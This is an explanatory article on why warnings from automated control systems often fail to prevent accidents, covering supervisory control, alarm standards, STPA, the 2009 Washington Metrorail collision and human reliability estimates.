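# Why monitoring alone fails when no one is watching an automated control system's warnings

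## Controllers, alarms and the people who supervise them

An automated control system measures a process, such as the temperature of a building or the flow of oil through a pipe, and issues commands to it without a person choosing each one. Most such systems also report on their own condition. They light lamps, sound buzzers, display messages and write to a log file so that a person can step in when the automation goes wrong. This arrangement is inexpensive and usually works. It fails when the machine gives a dangerous command and the warning appears as it should, but nobody reads it or acts on it.

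### The control loop

The basic unit of automation is the control loop. A sensor measures the process. A controller, which is a device or program, compares the measurement with a goal and picks a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command and changes the process. The sensor then measures the result.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, uses home heating as an example. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C and its sensor reads 18°C. The thermostat switches on the boiler and the radiators warm the air. When the reading rises a little above 20°C, the thermostat switches the boiler off. The house then cools and the cycle repeats, even if nobody is home.

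The thermostat cannot directly access the state of the room, so it relies on what engineers call a process model, an internal picture of the thing under control that it updates from the sensor. In the simplest thermostat, this model is a single number. Leveson and Thomas note that it can also include the temperature outside, or basic information about how temperatures normally fluctuate. If someone mounts the sensor beside a drafty window, the number is wrong, and the thermostat keeps the boiler burning in a house that is already hot, even though no part has broken. In a home, the result is a large gas bill. When such a command leads to a hazard, engineers call it an unsafe control action.

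### Supervisory control

A person who opens and closes the boiler's valve by hand is using manual control, which a thermostat replaces with automatic control. Large installations mostly use something in between, called supervisory control, in which the machine acts and a person watches it and may intervene. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* repeats the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, in which one or more people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" while the computer runs the control loop by itself.

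In *Automation*, Sheridan splits the operator's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Monitoring alone changes nothing in the process. The operator affects the process by programming the machine beforehand or by intervening.

In an aircraft example that Leveson and Thomas work through, a brake control unit engages the wheel brakes automatically on landing and pulses them if the wheels skid. The flight crew sets up the unit and must monitor the braking. If the unit malfunctions, the crew must disable it and brake by hand. The crew therefore controls the unit, which controls the brakes. The crew can only take over if it finds out about the malfunction, so the design needs feedback about faults in the unit as well as about the wheels.

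On the ground, the same arrangement often takes the form of a control room. The US pipeline rule in the Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2009) describes staff who sit at computer systems that gather readings from the field. They track routine operations and look out for developing abnormal conditions. When they find one, they may operate equipment through the computer, or they may alert somebody else and leave the action to them. (American pipeline regulators call these people "controllers". Elsewhere that word usually means the device or program, and the person is the operator.)

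Sheridan's strict definition requires the supervisor to receive information continually, but plenty of real supervision does not work that way. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by the engineers who keep Google's online services running, says that their teams carefully avoid needing anyone to "stare at a screen to watch for problems". Instead, software interrupts a person. This is a reasonable way to use people's time, but if the interruption does not arrive, or has no effect, nobody is supervising the system.

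### Indicators, logs and alarms

An indicator is any display, lamp, message or log entry that shows the state of a system. An alarm is a narrower category. The two main standards for industrial alarms are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Alarm Management*, by the consultancy exida, explains each clause of their definition. An alarm must be audible or visible. It must be meant for the operator, so a message for an engineer, a maintenance technician or a manager does not count. It must indicate an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or some other abnormal condition that requires a timely response.

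"Pump stopped" should not normally be an alarm, because pumps stop all the time. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Alarm management practical guide* (2021) advises plants not to present such normal events as alarms. Under the principles in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), every alarm should also have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to carry it out before things get worse. By that standard, a red lamp that nobody has instructions for is only an indicator.

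A log entry can describe the same fault as an alarm, often in more detail, but designers expect a different response to each. Rabenstein (2016), in a talk based partly on practice at the music-streaming company SoundCloud, sorted the output of monitoring software by expected response. If someone must act immediately, the message goes to a pager. If someone must act eventually, it goes to an issue tracker or, less desirably, to email. For messages used only for diagnostics, Rabenstein listed no expected response and gave the destination as "Nowhere / dashboards". A dashboard is a summary screen, which people see only if they open it.

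The IEC ranks these functions similarly. *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) lists the primary function of an alarm system as notifying operators of abnormal conditions and supporting their response. The event log and the historian, a long-term archive of alarms, are useful but come under additional functions. Google's engineers, for instance, use monitoring data to work out what else happened around the time a service slowed down. But people do this work after the trouble has started, and often after it has ended.

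A system can record a fault without giving anyone a reason to look. This matters when reading an account of an accident, because "the system recorded the fault" sounds similar to "the system raised an alarm."

### Monitoring and protection

A measurement that crosses a limit does not have to produce an alarm. As exida points out, it can also trigger a control action directly. This direct action distinguishes protection from monitoring, which only informs.

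A smoke detector makes a noise, and someone has to hear it and leave the house or fetch an extinguisher. A sprinkler releases water when heat opens its nozzle, whether or not anyone is in the building. The detector may well be more valuable to a family asleep upstairs, since it wakes them before the fire is large, but it does not protect an empty warehouse.

Railroads use both kinds of device, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *STC Compliance Manual* (2012) defines them separately. A cab signal shows the driver a condition that affects the movement of the train, so it doesn't help if the driver has fainted. Automatic train control applies the brakes in full and keeps them on until the train stops, the driver has it under control, or its speed falls to a set level.

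A protective function, such as an interlock or trip in a factory or power station, acts without waiting for a person. It puts the system into a safe state, a condition such as stopped or shut off in which the hazard cannot cause harm. For a boiler, this usually means turning the burner off. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent state, so its designers have to settle for a less clear-cut solution.

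A fail-safe system defaults to a safe state when a signal disappears or a part breaks. Leveson and Thomas give the example of air brakes, in which air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst line applies them. Old railway semaphores had a weight that dropped the arm to "stop" if the cable snapped.

Safety engineers generally prefer protection to warnings. *MIL-STD-882C*, a superseded edition of the US military's safety standard, ranks four options under the heading *System safety precedence*, from most to least preferred: design for minimum risk, incorporate safety devices, provide warning devices, and develop procedures and training. The ranking allows warnings, and designers use them when the better options are impossible or too expensive, or when it is too late to add them.

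### Information and action

Monitoring produces information, which prevents harm only if a person or a device, such as a relay or a sprinkler nozzle, acts on it. Google's engineers define monitoring as collecting, processing, aggregating and displaying data about a system. None of these activities closes a valve or otherwise intervenes in the system. Leveson and Thomas point out that when a safeguard has to detect a hazardous condition and then correct it, the detection may fail, or the correction may never happen or may come too late to prevent the loss.

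Monitoring is still useful, because an operator cannot correct a fault without some sign of it, and an alarm improves safety when a competent person is there to respond. HSE, the regulator, lets hazardous plants count certain alarms as protection against a major accident, and sets out the conditions in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries*. The plant has to include the sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator's response, and the valve or other equipment that carries out the response as part of that protection, so the alarm device alone does not count. These alarms also require more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than alarms for things such as product quality.

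HSE grades alarms by their probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that an alarm does not work when the plant needs it. If the probability is 0.1 or higher, the alarm can reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most. An alarm that meets the stricter requirements for a safety instrumented system can provide a larger reduction. The figure includes the operator's response, but HSE's guidance does not prescribe how reliable a plant should assume its operators to be.

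A hypothetical example shows how much an alarm's usefulness can depend on someone being there to notice it. Suppose the boiler in an apartment block starts to overheat dangerously once every five years on average, and the overheating alarm fails one time in ten when the caretaker is on duty. With a caretaker there around the clock, overheating goes uncorrected about once every fifty years. Now suppose the equipment stays the same, but the caretaker works only eight hours a day and the fault is equally likely at any hour. Two-thirds of the time, the boiler overheats when the basement is empty and no one notices the alarm. The alarm also fails in a tenth of the remaining cases, so 70 percent of overheating incidents go uncorrected, or about one every seven years.

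People use "no one was watching" to describe three situations, the most literal of which is an empty basement. A fix for one may do nothing for the others.

Sometimes there is literally nobody to see a warning. A boiler's warning lamp may come on at three in the morning behind a locked door, or the fault may go into a log file that nobody opens until the following week. A brighter lamp would not help in these cases, so the system has to either alert someone elsewhere or shut the boiler off.

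The caretaker may also be sitting in front of the lamp and not take it in, or take it in and not believe it, perhaps because it has come on every cold night this winter and has never meant anything. From the outside, this looks the same as when the basement is empty, because the lamp is lit and the boiler is burning in both cases. But here the warning has already reached the caretaker, so delivering it better would achieve little, and extra alarms could well make things worse.

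Sometimes a person notices a warning, understands it and believes it, but still does not stop the system. The caretaker may have orders not to cut the heating in January without the landlord's approval, may not know where the switch is, or may judge that the boiler will hold out until morning. Leveson and Thomas observe that a simple diagram of who controls what can expose some of these cases before anything goes wrong, because it shows feedback going to people with "no ability to do anything about it". Saying that "no one was watching" in such a case is false, and it tends to suggest adding a second caretaker, who would also leave the boiler burning if given the same orders.

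## How an automatic controller comes to give an unsafe command

A thermostat mounted beside a drafty window overheats the house because it responds correctly to a false reading. On June 22, 2009, the same kind of error killed nine people in Washington, D.C. The subway's automatic train control system failed to detect a train stopped near Fort Totten station and commanded the train behind it to accelerate to 55 mph. The fault had begun five days earlier. Computers had recorded it, and alarms had appeared on screens in the control center.

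### Four types of unsafe command

The idea of an unsafe control action comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) presented her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats safety as "a dynamic control problem rather than a failure prevention problem", according to a definition quoted in Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs*. Engineers apply STAMP to a particular design using a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

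STPA starts with the losses to prevent, whereas an engineer who thinks of safety as preventing failures starts by listing the parts of a system and asking what happens if each one breaks. After choosing the losses, the STPA analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what and asks when each command in it would be dangerous. The analyst then looks for reasons a controller might give a command when it is dangerous, such as a broken part, a badly placed sensor or a mistaken requirement.

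Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, sorts unsafe control actions into four types:

| Type | Hypothetical railroad example |
|---|---|
| Not giving a command causes a hazard | A train has stopped ahead, and the controller does not command the following train to brake |
| Giving a command causes a hazard | The controller commands a train to proceed at full speed toward a stopped train |
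| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The controller opens the doors before the train reaches the platform |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The controller commands a train to stop, then lifts the command while the track ahead is still blocked |

Whether any of these commands is dangerous depends on the state of the railroad at that moment. Full speed is the right command on a clear track, as is opening the doors at a platform. The controller's only information about the state of the railroad is its process model.

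### Correct logic and a false process model

*STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) describes a full process model as containing the current state of the system, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that should hold among the system's variables. If the model is wrong, a correct control algorithm can choose an unsafe command, and checking the algorithm for errors will not reveal the problem.

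A plane crash at Warsaw in September 1993 is a fairly clear example of software giving an unsafe command while working exactly as its designers intended. According to Thomas (2018), software on the Lufthansa Airbus A320 allowed the braking systems to work only after it determined that the plane was on the ground. It checked the weight on each main landing gear strut, which had to be at least 6.3 tons, and the speed of the wheels, which had to be at least 72 knots. The plane landed in a crosswind, one side first, on a runway so wet that the wheels slid over the water instead of turning properly, so the measurements did not show that it was on the ground. The wheel brakes were unavailable for four seconds and reverse thrust for nine, by which time the plane had used more than half of the runway. Two people died. Airbus afterwards lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

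In Washington the algorithm was also correct, but a piece of hardware supplied it with a false measurement.

### How a track circuit detects a train

The fullest account of the accident is *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) owned the railroad.

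WMATA's main line consists of about 3,000 electrically separate blocks of track, each with its own track circuit. A transmitter in a nearby equipment room sends a coded audio-frequency signal into the rails at one end of the block. If the block is empty, the signal travels along the rails to a receiver at the other end, which checks its strength and code. A good signal energizes a relay (an electrically operated switch), and the relay's arm rises to indicate that the block is vacant.

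When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal before it reaches the receiver. Engineers call this shunting. The receiver no longer gets a strong enough signal, so the relay loses power and its arm drops, which indicates that the block is occupied.

This is a fail-safe design. The dangerous mistake is to show an occupied block as vacant, so the circuit shows "vacant" only while it receives a valid signal. If a cable breaks or the transmitter fails, the signal disappears, the relay drops, and trains stop even when the block is vacant, which delays passengers but hurts no one.

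The part of the system that prevents collisions reads the relays and calculates a safe speed for each train from the positions of the trains ahead. It sends each train its speed as another coded signal through the rails, but only in blocks that show as occupied, since there is normally no reason to send commands to an empty block. As a second fail-safe, a train that receives no speed command defaults to 0 mph.

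If a block wrongly shows as vacant while a train is in it, the train receives no speed command and, by the fail-safe default, begins to stop. The train can therefore come to rest where the control system cannot detect it.

### The false "vacant" signal

During the night of June 16–17, 2009, a WMATA crew replaced an impedance bond, which connects the transmitter to the rails, on a block about half a mile north of Fort Totten station. With the new bond in place, the crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent before the relay would rise to show that the block was vacant. The new setting was well within the equipment's design range.

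At 55 percent, however, the transistors in the transmitter's amplifier gave off short bursts of unwanted signal, called parasitic oscillation. The bursts traveled through the metal of the equipment rack to a neighboring module, which amplified them, and from there to the block's receiver. Because the transistors oscillated only while they were transmitting, the bursts followed the rhythm of the genuine code. The receiver accepted them as a valid signal and kept the relay up. Since this signal never went through the rails, a train could not divert it.

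The effect depended on the power setting in a way the crew could hardly have guessed. In later NTSB tests, the oscillation did not prevent detection at either 30 or 60 percent.

The fail-safe design did not catch the fault because it guarded against the loss of a signal, and this fault produced an extra one. The NTSB calls this a "wrong-side failure", a railroad term for a signaling fault that leaves the system in an unsafe condition. A fail-safe design depends on its designers foreseeing how it can fail dangerously, and nobody had foreseen this failure. WMATA's 1980 fault tree, a diagram drawn up by a consulting firm to trace a collision back to its possible causes, left out faults in the train control equipment. The manufacturer knew that some modules oscillated continuously and considered this harmless. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had tested the modules for pulsed oscillation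 when they were made or installed.

A record of where trains had been a moment before could also have helped, but the program that calculated speed commands used only the current position of the relays. A train cannot vanish from the middle of a railroad, so if one disappears from a block without appearing in the next, that is strong evidence of a fault. In Thomas's terms, the process model contained the current state of the track but not how that state could change.

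### The collision

On the afternoon of June 22, train 214 was following another train closely toward Fort Totten. It entered the faulty block at about 25 mph, well below its permitted 45 mph. Once the whole train was inside the block, the control system stopped detecting it and its speed command defaulted to 0 mph. The six-car train was about 450 feet long and the block was 738 feet long, so the whole train came to rest inside. Its operator assumed the train ahead had caused the stop and waited for the speed command to return.

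Train 112 was behind train 214, running in automatic mode. At 4:56:41 p.m., while the control system could still detect train 214, train 112's speed command fell from 55 mph to 0. Train 112 stopped about 20 seconds later. Its operator told the passengers that there was a train ahead and they would be moving shortly.

At 4:57:20 the speed command went back up to 55 mph, and the train began to accelerate by itself. In Leveson's scheme, this was a command that was dangerous to give. An analyst could equally describe the error as a stop command that ended too soon, since the 0 mph command was correct but lasted only 39 seconds.

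A curve and a fence hid the stopped train. In NTSB sight tests the following month, its rear came partly into view from about 1,180 feet and fully into view from 470 feet. Investigators found the emergency brake button of train 112 pressed in. By their calculations, an operator who braked the instant the stopped train was in full view would still have hit it at about 24 mph, and one who braked three seconds later would have hit it at 44 mph. The damage suggested that train 112 was actually going about 49 mph when it hit. The operator and eight passengers died.

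The speed commands continued until impact because nothing the controller measured had changed. The relay was up, so the controller treated the block as vacant and commanded 55 mph, the correct speed for vacant track. The relay was still up when investigators reached the equipment room, even though both wrecked trains were sitting on the circuit.

The block's track circuit had failed to detect almost every train since the morning of June 17. WMATA typically ran 253 trains a day past this point in each direction from Monday to Thursday, 264 on Fridays and 153 on each weekend day, which suggests that the circuit missed more than a thousand trains before train 214. Each missed train lost its speed command on entering the block, coasted through, and was detected again when it reached the next one. An accident required a train to enter so slowly that it stopped with its whole length inside the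 block while another train was behind it, which could happen on any congested afternoon.

The NTSB found no record of a train operator reporting the lost speed commands. Brief losses were common on the railroad, so these seemed routine.

### The alarms in the control center

Staff in a control center in downtown Washington watched the trains on screens, normally with two people at each of three consoles. A computer collected data from the whole network every second and compared the patterns of occupied and vacant blocks. It could recognize some of the patterns that a faulty track circuit produces, and it raised an alarm when it found them.

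The computer raised about 5,000 alarms a week for blocks that seemed to show as occupied when no train was there, and about 3,000 a week for blocks that seemed to show as vacant when a train was there. Together, that is roughly one alarm every 75 seconds. About 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms.

WMATA had classed both kinds of alarm as "minor". Staff could acknowledge a minor alarm, but if they did nothing for 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. A colored symbol stayed on the track diagram while the computer could recognize the fault, then went back to normal. The false readings from the Fort Totten block would have produced alarms of this kind for five days.

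The software also removed "ghost" trains from the display. Faulty circuits often created these trains, which existed only on the screen. If all signs of a train disappeared and did not return within 30 seconds, the computer deleted the train without an alarm. It created and deleted more than 1,000 ghosts a week. On June 22 the same rules removed a real train. At 4:57:38 the label of train 214 disappeared from the display, and the train itself disappeared from the display a second later. About half a minute later, the crash cut the power to the track.

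Investigators could not establish what staff were supposed to do about track-circuit alarms. The NTSB wrote that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the people who saw them. It concluded that, given the system's design and the number of alarms, nobody could reasonably have expected staff to foresee the crash or alert either train's operator.

This finding is hard to dispute for the last minute. Only 48 seconds passed between the return of train 112's speed command and the loss of power. In that time, someone would have had to notice a symbol changing, realize that the missing train was real, and reach the operator by radio. The control center could not change the speed command because trackside equipment generated it. WMATA had also designed the displays to manage traffic, not to prevent collisions, and left the separation of trains to the automatic system.

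The preceding five days did allow plenty of time to notice that one block kept malfunctioning. But WMATA had asked nobody in the control center to look for such a pattern, and the display kept erasing the evidence. A more attentive person at the console might have spotted it, but a railroad should not rely on that.

### The near-collisions at Rosslyn

WMATA had seen this failure before, during the evening rush on June 7, 2005. A routing error caused trains to back up in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations. One of them stopped in the middle of a 900-foot block, and the track circuit did not detect it, so the train behind kept receiving speed commands. The operator of that second train saw the stopped train and braked, stopping an estimated 50 feet short. When the trains moved forward, the second train stopped in the same block and also went undetected. The operator of the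 next train used the emergency brakes and stopped about 20 feet short of it.

Human supervision worked on both occasions because the operators could see the train ahead in time. The reporting worked less well, as a WMATA engineer learned of the emergency braking about an hour and a half later by overhearing a conversation.

Engineers suspected an electrical fault between two cables but never confirmed it, and WMATA replaced every component of the circuit. One engineer kept the old modules in his office. Investigators had them tested after the Fort Totten crash and found a similar parasitic oscillation. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least October 1988, when the records began.

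The 2005 investigation gave WMATA two ways to find such circuits, a computer program and a better manual test.

The program, called the loss-of-shunt tool, searched the stored data for physically impossible movements. A four-car train cannot completely leave a block within three seconds of entering the next one. If a block turns vacant sooner than that, its circuit must have failed to detect the train. Engineers ran the tool weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department and recommended analyzing a three-hour peak period once a month. A WMATA superintendent later found no records of monthly runs, and the NTSB concluded that the tool had fallen into disuse.

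The data from the Fort Totten block would have shown the fault to anyone who ran the tool after the morning of June 17. The recommended monthly check would probably have missed it, since the check had only about a one-in-six chance of falling in the five days between then and the crash. Monthly checks would have been much more likely to catch a fault in another circuit, on the opposite track south of Fort Totten station, which had repeatedly failed to detect trains since December 2007. Finding that fault might have led engineers to the oscillation, or they might have replaced a few components and investigated no further, as they had at Rosslyn. After the crash, WMATA began reviewing the tool's results twice a day.

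In the simpler manual test, technicians lay a shunt, a conductor with about the same electrical resistance as a train's axle, across the rails and see whether the relay drops. The old procedure required one shunt, ten feet inside the transmitter end. The Rosslyn circuit had shown that a block could pass at its ends and still fail to detect a train in the middle, so on June 19, 2005, WMATA issued a bulletin requiring a shunt in the middle as well.

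The NTSB interviewed five technicians and a supervisor after the Fort Totten crash. All six had worked there in 2005, but none was familiar with the bulletin. The official test form had boxes for results at the two ends of the circuit but none for the middle.

The crew that installed the new bond in June 2009 saw that the circuit was "bobbing", or flickering between vacant and occupied with no train present. The crew leader reported this, and the maintenance desk opened a work order that nobody acted on before the crash. She also said that her crew had tested the block with shunts in three places. The NTSB doubted that one of those places was the middle, because the circuit consistently failed there when investigators tested it.

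Bobbing is an error in the safe direction, since it stops trains unnecessarily. About nine minutes before the first train of the morning, the bobbing eased and the relay began to stay up for minutes at a time. This would have looked like an improvement to anyone watching the relay. The recorded data showed that the circuit then did not detect the first train correctly, although the crew leader believed it had.

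Within about a day, other technicians did a routine quarterly inspection. They placed a single shunt near the transmitter, the one position where the circuit worked reliably, and the circuit passed. The NTSB concluded that the proper test on either visit would have exposed the fault in time to prevent the accident.

### A broken part or a control problem?

A skeptic might say that Leveson's vocabulary adds little at Fort Totten, where an electronic module malfunctioned, the system failed to detect a train, and people died. When WMATA replaced the modules on the other troublesome circuit nearby, that circuit stopped missing trains. The trade magazine Control quotes Leveson as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", but that describes Warsaw much better than Fort Totten.

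The hardware did malfunction, as the objection says, and STAMP does not require anyone to deny it, but it is hard to say in what sense the part was broken. The relays and impedance bonds met their specifications, and the power setting was within the design range. A technician who followed the manufacturer's maintenance instructions exactly would not have found the oscillation. It was a fairly common trait of an old design, and it became deadly in particular circumstances. In late 2009 WMATA tested 1,482 track circuits and found 208 with oscillation confined to the transmitter and another 82 in which it also reached the receiver. Only eight of those had a strong enough signal to need correction under WMATA's criteria.

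The two views also lead to different repairs. At Rosslyn, WMATA replaced the suspect parts, which dealt with one circuit but left similar modules in service elsewhere. In a control analysis, engineers start from the dangerous command and work out how the controller could come to give it. It might, for example, have a false "vacant" reading. The NTSB identified corrugated rails and cable faults, as well as parasitic oscillation, as possible causes of such readings. A check for trains that vanish between blocks could catch false readings from several of these causes without anyone having to predict each one.

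This is easier to see after the accident than before it. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that fault trees and other traditional tools assume a set of accident causes that is no longer complete. WMATA's fault tree is weak evidence for that, because the consultants never applied it to the train control equipment. A thorough fault tree might have included a false "vacant" reading that a careless STPA left out.

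### Two ways of stating the cause

The NTSB named two probable causes of the Fort Totten collision. The track circuit modules failed, which made the control system stop detecting train 214 and send speed commands to train 112 until impact. WMATA also failed to ensure that its staff used the improved test across the whole system. The NTSB listed contributing factors, including WMATA's lack of a safety culture, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance plan, and weak oversight by WMATA's board and by state and federal bodies.

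Leveson wants accident models to help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organizational ones, rather than just assign blame. According to a summary in Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, one of her complaints about the traditional chain of events is that the investigator chooses where to stop tracing it back. The NTSB traced the chain in this accident as far back as the limited legal powers of a federal agency, so its report is hardly an example of blaming the last person to touch the equipment. But its statement still ranks the factors as probable causes or contributing ones, which Leveson's approach does not need to do.

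Her approach would instead examine what picture of the railroad each level of control was working from. The speed-control equipment had a relay that showed an empty block, the control center had a screen from which the computer had removed a train, and the technicians had a circuit that had passed its test. Each picture was false, but the action taken at each level made some sense given that picture.

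The biggest practical difference concerns the speed-control program's lack of memory, which the NTSB discusses in the body of the report but leaves out of the probable cause. The NTSB had already responded to this weakness on July 13, 2009, three weeks after the crash, by urging WMATA to check the track data continuously for trains that disappeared and to have the resulting alerts prompt actions such as stopping trains immediately.

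## What has to happen between a warning and a prevented accident

Without an automatic stop of the kind that the NTSB urged after Fort Totten, a warning can prevent an accident only by getting a person to act. This takes several steps, which together make up the response chain:

1. **Detect.** A sensor or program picks up the hazard.
2. **Deliver.** The warning reaches a place where the operator could see or hear it.
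3. **Be present.** The operator is there.
4. **Notice.** The operator takes the warning in.
5. **Understand.** The operator works out what it means and believes it.
6. **Decide.** The operator chooses a response and has the authority to carry it out.
7. **Act in time.** The response takes effect before the harm does.

An accident can still happen when most of the steps between the warning and the response succeed. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Kelly and Boring, 2009), describes the case of an 82-year-old woman who had radiotherapy on November 16, 1992. The treatment involved moving a small, intensely radioactive source through five catheters in her body. The source went easily into four of them but would not go into the fifth, so the physician ended the session. At some point during the failed attempts, a radiation monitor in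 the room began flashing red.

The physician and three technologists knew about the alarm but thought the monitor was malfunctioning, so they reset it and sent the patient back to her nursing home. Nobody used the available portable radiation meter. The source was still inside her, and it stayed there for almost four days until the catheter holding it fell out. She died the next day, and the NRC's medical consultant judged the radiation a probable contributing cause.

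The first four steps worked in this case. The fifth failed because four people saw a correct warning and did not believe it, so a more sensitive monitor would have made no difference.

### The argument against relying on warnings

The general argument has four premises:

1. A warning by itself changes nothing in the process.
2. A warning therefore averts harm only if every link in the response chain holds.
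3. The links often fail.
4. Better detection repairs only one link.

If all four are true, a company can spend heavily on better monitoring and prevent few additional accidents.

The distinction between monitoring and protection implies that a warning changes nothing by itself. The claim that every link in the chain from warning to prevented accident must hold needs qualifying, because harm often fails to occur for other reasons. More than a thousand trains crossed the faulty block near Fort Totten without a collision, and this was not because of any warning. A link can also fail at first and hold later. A caretaker who sleeps through a boiler alarm at 3:00 may wake up at 3:10 if it is still sounding, or a tenant may come down to complain about the noise. Human reliability analysts, who estimate how often people make errors in technical systems, call such second chances recovery factors.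 If the analyst counts them as part of the chain, every link must hold for the warning itself to help prevent an accident.

Only measurement can show how often the links between a warning and a prevented accident fail, and the rate varies enormously between a staffed control room and a locked basement. The benefit of better detection can mostly be worked out by arithmetic.

### Multiplying the links

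The following figures are illustrative and do not describe a real plant. Suppose detection and delivery each work 95 percent of the time. Presence, noticing, understanding and timely action, which here includes the decision, each work 90 percent of the time. The chance that the whole chain works is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

The chain fails about two times in five, even though no single link looks especially bad. A perfect detector would raise the success rate only to about 62 percent, while having somebody always present would raise it to about 66 percent. If nobody is present, the success rate is zero, however good the other five numbers are.

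A chain of six links is hard to make highly reliable. For the whole chain to work 90 percent of the time, each link has to work about 98.3 percent of the time. For the chain to work 99 percent of the time, each link can fail only about once in 600 occasions.

By the same arithmetic, improving detection can sometimes make a large difference. If the detector in the example caught only 30 percent of hazards, the chain would work 19 percent of the time, and a detector that caught 95 percent would triple that. A plant with poor sensors should probably fix them first.

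Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier links have held. An analyst who measures how well operators notice alarms on quiet afternoons and applies the result to an emergency will overestimate the chance that the chain holds. Averages can also mislead. "Present 90 percent of the time" might mean that the operator steps out for six minutes every hour, or that the room is empty for more than two hours every night. In the second case the chain does not work at all during those hours, but managers at least know when they need another arrangement.

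Nuclear engineers multiply the probabilities of successive steps to estimate how likely people are to complete a task. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, draw a tree in which each task branches into success and failure, and the probability at each branch depends on what happened before it. In one of their examples, a control room operator has to order a colleague elsewhere in the plant to check one valve, check or open some others, and isolate the pump rooms. They estimate a 1 percent chance of omitting the order and the same chance of omitting each of the three jobs. The chance that neither person omits anything is therefore 0.99 to the fourth power, or about 96 percent, before any adjustment for stress.

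### The time budget

The last step, correcting the fault in time, depends on the process safety time, which is the interval between a fault and the harm it will cause if nobody intervenes. The operator has only part of that time to act, because the fault takes time to trigger the alarm and the process takes time to respond to the correction.

Suppose a boiler will burst 20 minutes after its thermostat sticks. The temperature takes 6 minutes to reach the alarm limit, and the water keeps heating for 2 minutes after someone cuts the burner. That leaves 12 minutes for the caretaker, who takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 4 to get down to the basement, 3 to work out what is wrong and 1 to turn off the burner. These steps take 9 minutes in total, so the caretaker prevents the burst with 3 minutes to spare. Having to phone the landlord for permission could easily use up those 3 minutes.

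Kelly and Boring do the same calculation for a nuclear accident in which the reactor core would be damaged after six hours. Operators have to complete six tasks that together take 197.5 minutes, leaving a margin of 162.5 minutes. But two of the tasks take more than an hour each, and a serious delay in either would consume much of that margin.

Average times are not enough for this comparison. If the caretaker needs 9 minutes on average but sometimes needs 15, the boiler sometimes bursts. IDHEAS, a newer method from the NRC, models this uncertainty.

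The time available to respond also depends on which event it is counted from. At Fort Totten, the control center had 48 seconds from the second train's speed command, but five days from the track circuit fault. A warning about a fault can leave far more time than a warning about the imminent accident it will cause, but it is also easier to put off.

### Estimates of human error

The best-known attempt to turn time into a probability of error is the work of Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann for the NRC. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, estimated the chance that a control room crew would still not have correctly diagnosed a single abnormal event after a given time:

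| Time since a compelling signal | Estimated chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 |

These numbers have wide uncertainty ranges. At 30 minutes, the handbook gives a factor of ten in either direction, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

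The table covers only part of the response chain. As Bell and Swain explain, it describes the collective performance of a crew after a compelling indication that something is wrong, so detection, delivery and presence have already succeeded. If the warning is an entry in a log that nobody opens, the period the table measures never begins. The table also leaves out the time and errors involved in carrying out the response. Most of the handbook's estimates also assume licensed, experienced staff in a reasonably comfortable control room, conditions very different from those of a caretaker responding at three in the morning.

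The evidence behind the figures is thin. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the handbook's error rates are extrapolations from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the uncertainty ranges come from subjective judgment. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987) report in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program* that the curve relating time to diagnosis came primarily from expert opinion.

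Weston and colleagues asked instructors and operators to judge how difficult various problems were to recognize and evaluate, then timed crews dealing with those problems in a simulator of the LaSalle nuclear plant. The judgments were inconsistent and had little or no relation to the crews' actual times. This is a reason to doubt any method that relies heavily on expert judgment, though it doesn't show that the handbook's curve is wrong, because the study tested only difficulty ratings. Weston and colleagues then built ten separate curves from simulator data. Decades later, IDHEAS still used error probabilities estimated by a panel of experts.

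Analysts who want a quicker estimate can use SPAR-H, a simplified method that Kelly and Boring teach. It starts with an error rate of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action, then multiplies these rates to reflect the circumstances. It treats failure as certain if there is too little time. For a diagnosis, barely adequate time multiplies the error rate by 10, high stress by 2 and a poor display by 10. Barely adequate time and high stress together raise the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 1 percent to 20 percent.

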